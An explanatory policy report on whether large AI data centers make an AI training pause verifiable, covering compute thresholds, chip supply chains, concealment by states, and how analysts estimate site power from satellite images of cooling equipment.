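# Using large, identifiable data centers to verify an AI pause

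## Why visible data centers might make a pause checkable

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed halt, for a stated time, to training AI models above a stated limit. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. Companies do most of the training for the most capable ("frontier") models in very large data centers, which are groups of buildings full of specialized chips. The biggest draw as much electricity as a city. A government that joined a pause would want to know whether the other parties were complying, and researchers disagree about whether these data centers would make compliance easier or harder to check.

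On one view, data centers make a pause harder to check, because so much hardware already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Even if a treaty stopped all production of new chips, these could still be used to train a model. Public information links 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that on the order of a million would stay unaccounted for.

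The reply is that much of the same stock sits in a small number of places, uses enormous amounts of power and is easy to see. Put as an argument, the reply has four premises, and different evidence bears on each:

1. Frontier training needs very many chips. The size of recent training runs supports this. Progress in algorithms weakens it, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation.
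2. The chips work best close together. This is how engineers build clusters today, though tests of training across distant sites count against it.
3. Nobody can hide a site that large. Satellite surveys and studies of concealment are the main evidence.
4. A verifier who has found a site can learn what it is doing. Here one has to look at attempts to recognize training from outside, and at what inspectors could see from within.

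A verifier who could locate every data center but not find out what each was used for could not tell a pause from normal operation.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that verification could probably work even at short notice, given substantial political will and some participation by the monitored countries. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that outside observation shows enough. They expect satellite and infrared images to help find hidden sites but to struggle with well-concealed ones. Others expect distributed training, in which computers at several separate sites train one model, to undo the advantage of large, visible data centers. Scher and Thiergart also list distributed training among the core difficulties, and partly for that reason they would rather track chips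 than rely on detecting secret data centers.

### Computation and power

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on its scores. Inference means running an existing model to produce answers or actions. The same chips can usually do both training and inference.

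A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, they often express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents how the research organization maps AI data centers, sets one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is the speed for 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. It excludes "sparsity", a way of skipping zeros that doubles the speed listed on Nvidia's data sheet. The same chip does about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a limit in FLOP per second is ambiguous unless it specifies the number format.

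A larger site can finish the same training run sooner. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes this rate for a large run. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s would need nearly three years to do the same run, and a site of 1.1 million H100-equivalents would need nine days.

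IT power is the electricity a data center's computers use, and facility power is what the whole data center uses, including cooling and losses. For Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load, Epoch AI estimates that servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the graphics processors (GPUs) inside them, because servers also contain memory, ordinary processors and network parts. All the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. By these estimates, the GPUs use about 41 percent of the electricity that enters the site.

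In a cluster of 100,000 of the older H100s, the GPUs alone draw about 70 MW, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW at peak, according to Nvidia documentation cited by the vendor SMC, so the servers for 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Switches and other network equipment bring the total IT power to about 150 MW, and cooling and losses would bring facility power to around 200 MW.

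### The largest sites today

The current leaders are far beyond that. The table's power and capacity figures come from Epoch AI, and the last column gives their ratio.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
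| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a site that draws 1 GW uses as much electricity as about a million US homes. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's survey have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the survey covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 percent interval: 30 to 79 percent). If the central estimate is about right, these 96 sites hold nearly half of the capacity that a pause would have to cover. That is a short list by arms control standards, though the other half would be harder to check.

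These sites are also very new. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the planned Abilene site at more than 250 times the computing power of that cluster. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt doubles about every two years. A given amount of forbidden training therefore needs a smaller and smaller site, which makes it harder for a verifier to find by looking for power and heat.

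Demand for computation has so far outrun this gain in efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training computation for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, and Epoch AI gives a factor of about five for frontier models. The premise that frontier training needs very many chips is well supported for now, at least for developers in the United States who want to stay at the frontier. Sites elsewhere are smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2. A pause would have to cover sites of that size too.

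### Why developers put the chips together

When many chips train one model, each processes a share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine these proposed changes, called gradients, before they take the next step. A large run repeats this cycle many times, and chips do no useful work while they wait for data from other chips. Developers therefore want fast links, and the fastest links are short. Teague and colleagues give a reach of about 3 meters for the copper cables between racks and roughly 50 meters for the optical cables that connect racks to the first layer of switches. The switching equipment is also bulky. One reference design for 8,192 GPUs has 256 switches in the first layer and 36 more above them.

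The other reason is that large training runs need frequent repairs. Meta's training run for the largest version of Llama 3 used 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop roughly every half hour. Much of the repair work is manual, such as reseating optical connectors, cleaning dust from fibers and swapping failed parts. On land, technicians can restore a run within minutes and finish full repairs within hours, which is much easier with staff and spare parts in one place. Teague and colleagues find that this need for hands-on work, more than power or cooling, makes a large training run on the seabed difficult.

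Training at a single large site is convenient, but Epoch AI has argued that it isn't necessary. Its researchers sketched a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fiber. They found that the distance would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days and that the network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs. They still expected companies to prefer single campuses where enough power was available, because every long link adds a point of failure and every site needs its own permits. In its explainer on data centers, Epoch AI guessed that centralized training would remain the norm for two years, but called this far from certain.

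The 23 sites would still be easy to find, however, because each would have at least 300 MW, twice the IT power of the 100,000-chip cluster above. The argument for visibility fails only if a developer can divide a run among sites too small to notice. Scher and Thiergart point out that companies now train in a few large data centers because nothing forbids it, whereas a state that wanted to evade a ban might link sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Reinforcement learning makes this somewhat easier, since much of the computation goes into separate attempts at tasks, which need little communication with each other. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* concludes that governments should still be able to keep track of frontier training, with a shift to reinforcement learning as the main reservation. Epoch AI thinks groups that pool computers over the ordinary internet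 are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computation this decade, although such training grows about twentyfold a year. Methods that need less communication could change these judgments.

### Why a gigawatt site is hard to keep secret

Dense packing also makes the buildings conspicuous. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs stands a little over 2 meters tall on about half a square meter of floor, and its processors use more than 100 kW, around ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work. Fans and ordinary air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips and carry the heat to large chillers or cooling towers, which have to be outdoors. Satellite images of Abilene show rows of this equipment surrounding each building.

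Epoch AI concludes from this that the location of a gigawatt site is hard to hide, and adds that secrecy is also difficult because building one takes thousands of people from many organizations. Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and nobody can fully vet such a workforce. Epoch AI therefore finds the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, somewhat inapt.

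The claim is persuasive for gigawatt sites that companies build in the ordinary way, but weaker for smaller sites that a state tries to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, though that figure rests on a single open study of satellite images. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The size matters because a site with 10,000 would need years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, while one with 100,000 would need about 100 days. Amazon's standard data centers are also hard to identify because they show no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as power densities rise. Teague and colleagues think a hidden site is more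 likely to be underground or disguised as a factory than on the seabed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one verification method among others, probably for reasons like these.

### Finding a site and knowing its use

The premise that a verifier can learn what a site is doing has the least support. During a pause on training, companies would presumably keep serving their existing models, and a data center doing so still draws power and gives off heat. It is often unclear even who is using a site, because AI companies rent much of their capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under arrangements that Epoch AI describes as often secret.

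An essay in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks places large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos and fermenters in how easily they can be verified. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspector who goes in to find out may also see commercial secrets. AI clusters are physical installations with heavy needs for power, cooling and networking, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs. Closer access would settle more questions about compliance, but it would also show a rival how a laboratory works and how quickly a state can mobilize its computing capacity.

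Scher and Thiergart agree that using power consumption alone to tell workloads apart is likely to be difficult against a well-resourced state. They are still optimistic because physical inspection can often replace the ideal technical methods, many of which do not exist yet. A visible site is therefore useful mainly because it gives inspectors somewhere to go.

### What has no comparable physical sign

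Large data centers are still easier to detect than most other things one might want to restrict. A researcher can memorize a better training algorithm and walk out of the building with it. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied onto a hard drive. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of them, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single drive. Small experiments need hardware, but very little of it is visible from outside. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with outdoor cooling units like those on many commercial buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

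A halt to very large training runs is easier to check than a halt to AI research, but a pause that allowed research to continue would slowly become harder to check. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the parties would have to lower their computing limit over time to keep covering the same capabilities, and that each reduction would require the verifier to look for smaller data centers, which are much more numerous. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide exceeded 0.1 MW, but that only 335 to 1,325 of them exceeded 10 MW.

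## Deciding what the pause forbids and what must be checked

How small a site the verifier has to find depends on what the pause forbids. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, there are countless proposals for slowing AI, and no one knows exactly what a slowdown would look like. A pause could switch data centers off, freeze the construction of new ones, end the production of chips that can train AI, ban training but allow inference, or cap the size of training runs. Satellite images would show many violations of the first two rules, but a verifier would usually need more than satellite images to check the other three.

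### Switching sites off or building no new ones

The easiest rule to check is that every AI data center above a given size must be off, because the verifier would not need to know what the chips were computing. A running 100 MW site would give off a great deal of heat. Inspectors could also confirm from inside a site that the machines had no power. Undeclared sites would still be a problem, as they would under any of these rules.

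In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, present a complete draft treaty between the United States, China and other states. The draft treats shutdown as a last resort, requiring owners to power off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify well enough. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutdown as the last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. A major drawback of making shutdown the main rule is that people would lose the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues want to preserve.

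A freeze on new construction is nearly as easy to observe. A violation would require a building site with a large workforce, a new power connection and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites could photograph for months before any chips ran. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states could probably monitor all the relevant facilities and prevent new ones with little effect on consumer hardware. That seems right for sites of hundreds of megawatts. But a freeze would still allow training at existing sites. Colossus 2 alone could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under three days, and its owner could swap old chips for faster ones without changing the building.

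A freeze on data center construction makes more sense as a supplement to a ban on training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal for a verified five-year pause from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Computing capacity would keep growing during such a pause even if both sides complied, so a party that started cheating late would need less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that started early. Freezing construction would slow that growth, but it would also block new data centers that would only serve existing models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, mention broad bans on new data centers as an example of the poorly reasoned measures a political backlash might produce. They want governments to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of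 existing AI as little as possible.

### Ending the production of chips that can train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", in which factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict operations needed for training, making it impractical to train a new frontier model even with a very large number of them. Manufacturers could also make chips that run only approved models.

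The most restrictive type of chip has the architecture and weights of one approved model built into its circuits. Such chips exist, but companies replace their frontier models so often that the chips soon lose their value. A pause would remove that drawback, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English.

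One possible violation is a factory that still makes training chips. Outsiders would look for it through the supply chain, which includes very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. The machines are so large that delivering one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fithian thinks China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own but is still some way from finishing it.

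The millions of existing chips are harder to handle. The plan would phase them out once enough inference-only chips were available. Until then, someone would have to find them and check that nobody trained on them. Fithian argues that the size of frontier runs makes this manageable. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas. A cheater would have to disguise what that many chips were doing for that long. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that a small training run on a single computer may be impossible to detect, and that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

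They expect that a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. With enough cooperation, states could still allow some research in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training chips for declared and transparent work. A verifier would have to make sure that the preserves stayed separate from everything else.

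Scher and colleagues consider a blunter version, a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They prefer to let monitored production continue because the chips have valuable permitted uses. Inference-only chips would preserve much of that value, so the hardwired pause is more attractive than a ban on new chips if engineers can make the restriction hard to remove. For the first years, though, the old chips would still be in place, so verifiers would face all the difficulties of a ban on training.

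### Banning training while inference continues

Under this rule, a data center may run but may not do certain kinds of computation, so a satellite image cannot show whether its owner has complied.

One way to simplify the check is to restrict how companies use their total computing capacity. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require companies to use all of it on inference for outside users, as a stopgap until better rules are ready. An auditor could then compare the work done for customers with the site's capacity and ask the company to explain any large gap. The auditor would still need access to the company's records, and the company could invent customers.

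Technical checks on the computation itself would be stronger, but they are immature. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the author would trust these checks to slow training substantially only if at least one of three methods worked: proofs that account for more than 95 percent of a chip's computation or memory, wiping the memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs so strictly that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

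Another question is whether inference should stay legal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities that authorities may need. *The Closing Window* (2026) would permit inference on the ground that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If systems became that dangerous, verifiers would also have to look for prohibited uses, such as weapons development or automated AI research, or confirm that chips ran only approved models. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous.

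They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very much by themselves. That judgment may not hold for long, since Fist and colleagues now describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development. If inference can do much of the work of AI research, a pause that doesn't restrict inference has a large gap, even when the data center is easy to identify.

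### Capping the size of training runs

A ban on all training would cover models that a student can train on one computer, so most detailed proposals forbid only training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The amount of computation serves as a substitute because people can define and measure it.

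Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. Governments cannot recall models whose weights are already public, but they can try to prevent large modifications. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, with its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it in writing. The limits are low by current standards. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times that limit.

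The draft also avoids the ambiguity about number formats by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot lower the count by switching to 8-bit numbers, although the switch would still make the run finish sooner.

To enforce the limit on total computation, the draft sets a second limit on hardware. Any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, and each state would have to register all such groups within 120 days. Chips count as a group if they share a location, are connected by fast links, or work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They fit in two servers that together draw about 20 kW, so an outsider has almost no chance of seeing them. Scher and colleagues rely on sales records, interviews with technicians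 and police powers to find clusters of this size. They rate sites of 100,000 chips as easy to find and sites of 10,000 as probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and think finding sites below 100 may become quite difficult.

They also describe a phased alternative, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later, but this would give a state more time to hide chips. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for fitting the rule to what others can detect. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

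Other authors propose higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues and 10²⁷ FLOP for one by Miotti and colleagues. Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, which they call a Global Compute Pause Button, combines caps on computation with chip registries and "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a valid license to keep working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that such international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require.

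Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) also uses 10²⁷ FLOP. In its example, the US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed that figure. The computation used to fine-tune a model is added to the computation used to train the original, so a developer could not avoid the limit by splitting one large run into an initial run and a series of later ones. Aguirre also proposes a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, which is about the speed of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. An outsider can estimate whether a site is larger than that, but not whether it runs one model or hundreds.

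Earlier proposals ranged even more widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP, proposed by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. A single H100 can perform 10²¹ FLOP in about a month.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre includes any measure for finding hidden computing capacity, such as satellite surveillance or whistleblower protection. This omission is more serious at a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²⁷, because much smaller sites can reach the lower limit.

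### Declaring large runs instead of banning them

A milder rule would let large runs continue but require developers to declare them. Aguirre would have companies in the United States register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, had a weaker requirement that started at 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider could not directly see an unreported run, which would violate such a rule, but a list of large sites would help to expose it. If a company's declared work accounted for only half of its known capacity, the verifier could ask about the rest.

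Plan A goes further: each side would declare its computing capacity, inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centers, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Fist and colleagues want governments to start with transparency and better verification technology, partly because they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Declaring capacity would not stop anything by itself, but it would give a later pause a baseline and let states test the procedures while mistakes would still do little harm.

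### From a compute threshold to the size of a site

A training run's length is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilization). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 H100s the same run would take about eight years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about 29 days and 16 H100s about five years. Scher and colleagues put the time for 16 H100s at two years because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization.

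The table shows how many H100s a violator would need to reach each threshold in a given time, under the 16-bit assumptions. The last column assumes about 2 kW of facility power per H100.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed in 29 days | H100s needed in one year | H100s needed in five years | Facility power for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 79 | 16 | 0.16 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 790 | 160 | 1.6 MW |
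| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 7,900 | 1,600 | 16 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 79,000 | 16,000 | 160 MW |

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a violator willing to wait longer needs fewer chips. In a normal race, a five-year training run makes no sense because competitors would overtake it long before it finished. During a pause, competitors would not be advancing, so a slow run becomes more worthwhile, and the length of the pause matters as much as the chip threshold.

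Suppose a verifier reliably finds every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents and nothing smaller. The largest site it could miss would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight years, or four with 8-bit numbers. It would reach 10²⁶ in about nine months, or five with 8-bit numbers, and 10²⁵ within a month. On these figures, monitoring the visible sites could support a pause at 10²⁷ FLOP for several years and one at 10²⁶ for some months. Even a short pause at 10²⁵ or below would require the verifier to account for the chips themselves. If a state hid a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, even a pause at 10²⁷ FLOP would hold for only about nine months. Falling compute needs would shorten all of these times.

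Higher thresholds are easier to check but leave less room for error. *AI breakout time* argues that a higher threshold shortens the time a violator needs to advance from the permitted level to a dangerous one, because the permitted models themselves speed up research. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed Grok 4. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms, but this lower cap requires their verifier to keep track of clusters small enough to fit in a closet.

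## Finding large data centers and estimating their capacity from outside

To estimate another country's computing capacity, a verifier can start with methods that outsiders already use. Epoch AI's work is the best-documented example, because it publishes its procedure along with its results. Its analysts learn of a site from documents or news, locate it in satellite images and work out when each building opened. Then they estimate the site's power and use that to estimate how many chips it holds. None of this requires the owner's permission, but each step adds uncertainty, and so far the analysts have mostly studied sites whose owners were not trying to hide them.

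### Leads from news, permits and company statements

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centers by reading company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts. Its analysts first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times article. They find other sites by accident. While looking for one part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site they hadn't known about.

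In the United States, permits are among the most informative documents. Data centers keep backup generators, usually diesel, which pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit. The permit gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many applications also contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings, the address and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup to run the whole site at peak load, so adding up the generators' capacities gives a first estimate of the site's peak power demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because more of the largest sites now have much less backup capacity than their peak load.

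Companies also publish some figures. The 2024 impact report from Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs. Grid operators announce large new loads, many of which are data centers.

Permits show what a company plans to build, which may differ from what is on the site. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, the permitted generating capacity was close to the capacity on site, but the machines were different. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that regulators issued a permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW. In mid-May, satellite images showed about 59 turbines totaling 1.3 GW, many of them on trailers, and the company had not yet installed any of the permanent units.

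Some local governments don't put permits online, and practice varies even more between countries. A government that joined a pause in good faith could supply the missing documents, but a verifier could hardly expect honest paperwork for a site a government wanted to hide.

### Searching the images and recognizing a data center

Often a lead names only a city or county. The analysts then search the area by eye, using Google Earth and images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program. In Madison County, Mississippi, they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. If they can't locate the site from the images, they use AI tools to look for a document with a more precise address.

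Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, but each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a building for 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover roughly 2,000 square meters, or only about 20 pixels. An analyst might notice a building of that size but could not identify it. Commercial satellites take much sharper pictures. The table combines the requirements given by Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists.

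| Step | What the analyst has to see | Pixel size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Following construction | Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs | 10 m |
| Recognizing a data center | Large cooling units, backup generators, substation | 50 cm or smaller |
| Estimating power | The fans on each cooling unit | 30 cm or smaller |
| Estimating chips | Nothing outside the building shows them | No resolution is enough |

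Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling equipment looks like rectangular units with fans on top, usually around the building or on the roof. The backup generators are narrow boxes without fans, arranged in regular rows along the walls. The substation nearby, in the United States, looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames, transformers and cables. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a very large building with only trucks and loading areas visible around its edges is probably a warehouse.

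These are rules of thumb. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often inside buildings, where an analyst cannot count the transformers. A substation beside a data hall may serve a neighboring site, and a data center may get its power from a plant far away. Some sites also mix building types. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's description of Prometheus as a mixture of weatherproof tents, space in shared data centers and Meta's traditional buildings.

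The analyst also has to decide where a site ends. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* treats buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or facility operator and are, as a rule of thumb, within 10 km of each other. A pause agreement that counted each building separately would produce a longer list of smaller sites, some of which might fall below the threshold for declaration.

Searching for data centers without any lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to it, because even a very large data center may look too generic for an analyst to recognize without already knowing its location. Clouds also block the view in some regions for long periods, and repeated images of the same place are expensive. At the starting price of roughly $15 per square kilometer, imaging China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about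 $144 million.

A government could afford that, and the large powers have their own satellites. It could also search some areas less closely, since a site of several hundred megawatts needs either a strong grid connection or its own power plant. Finding enough trained people to examine the images would be harder. Software could sort the images first, but the Federation considers automatic detection still largely conceptual, because it would need many training images and an accurate way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

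### Dating the construction

Data centers open in stages, so analysts compare images of the same site over months or years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* traces the construction of a Google site in Nebraska. Workers began clearing the land in November 2021. Epoch AI dates the opening of the first building to April 2024, when the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. An image from May 2026 showed only minor work remaining on the third building, so Epoch AI assumed it opened at the end of June. Such dates can easily be wrong by a few months.

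An error of that size would matter little if the aim were to spot a new site before it could run. Epoch AI finds that even the fastest projects take over a year from empty land to operation, and the Federation says a data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. A verifier who looked at each region a few times a year would have several chances to notice a large project. Early images also show features that the roof later hides, such as foundations, which can show where the rows of racks will go and so help in estimating capacity.

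The Federation tested this kind of monitoring on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the project on October 15, 2024, with 20 data halls of 5 MW each, and said that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. An image from May 2024 already showed two fenced construction yards, but an analyst could not have told from it that a data center was planned.

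Later announcements were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground in the east, and the metal framework neared completion only around August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to begin operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

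Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a government evading a pause would want to understate its own. Satellite images can reveal either kind of misstatement if the analyst knows which plot of land to watch. Sentinel-2's low resolution was sufficient at Ajman because the site covers about 100,000 square meters, or 1,000 pixels.

### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the team begins with cooling because it often has little other information about power. To learn how much heat each type of equipment can remove, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of products. The resulting statistical model estimates a unit's capacity from its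 type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies. Two formulas then give the power:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Here it means the ratio at peak capacity, which is higher than the yearly average because cooling takes more electricity on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others unless it has better information. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from lighting and power supplies, so it lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

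One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From an image, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion treats three gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4.396 kW of heat removal. The permit figure therefore comes to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

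The check covers only the first part of the calculation. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, seven towers of this size could support 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's history of the site lists only 79 MW for each building. Spare towers installed for repairs, hot weather or later expansion might explain some of the gap. Cooling capacity is better treated as an upper limit on the power a building can use continuously than as a measurement of its actual use.

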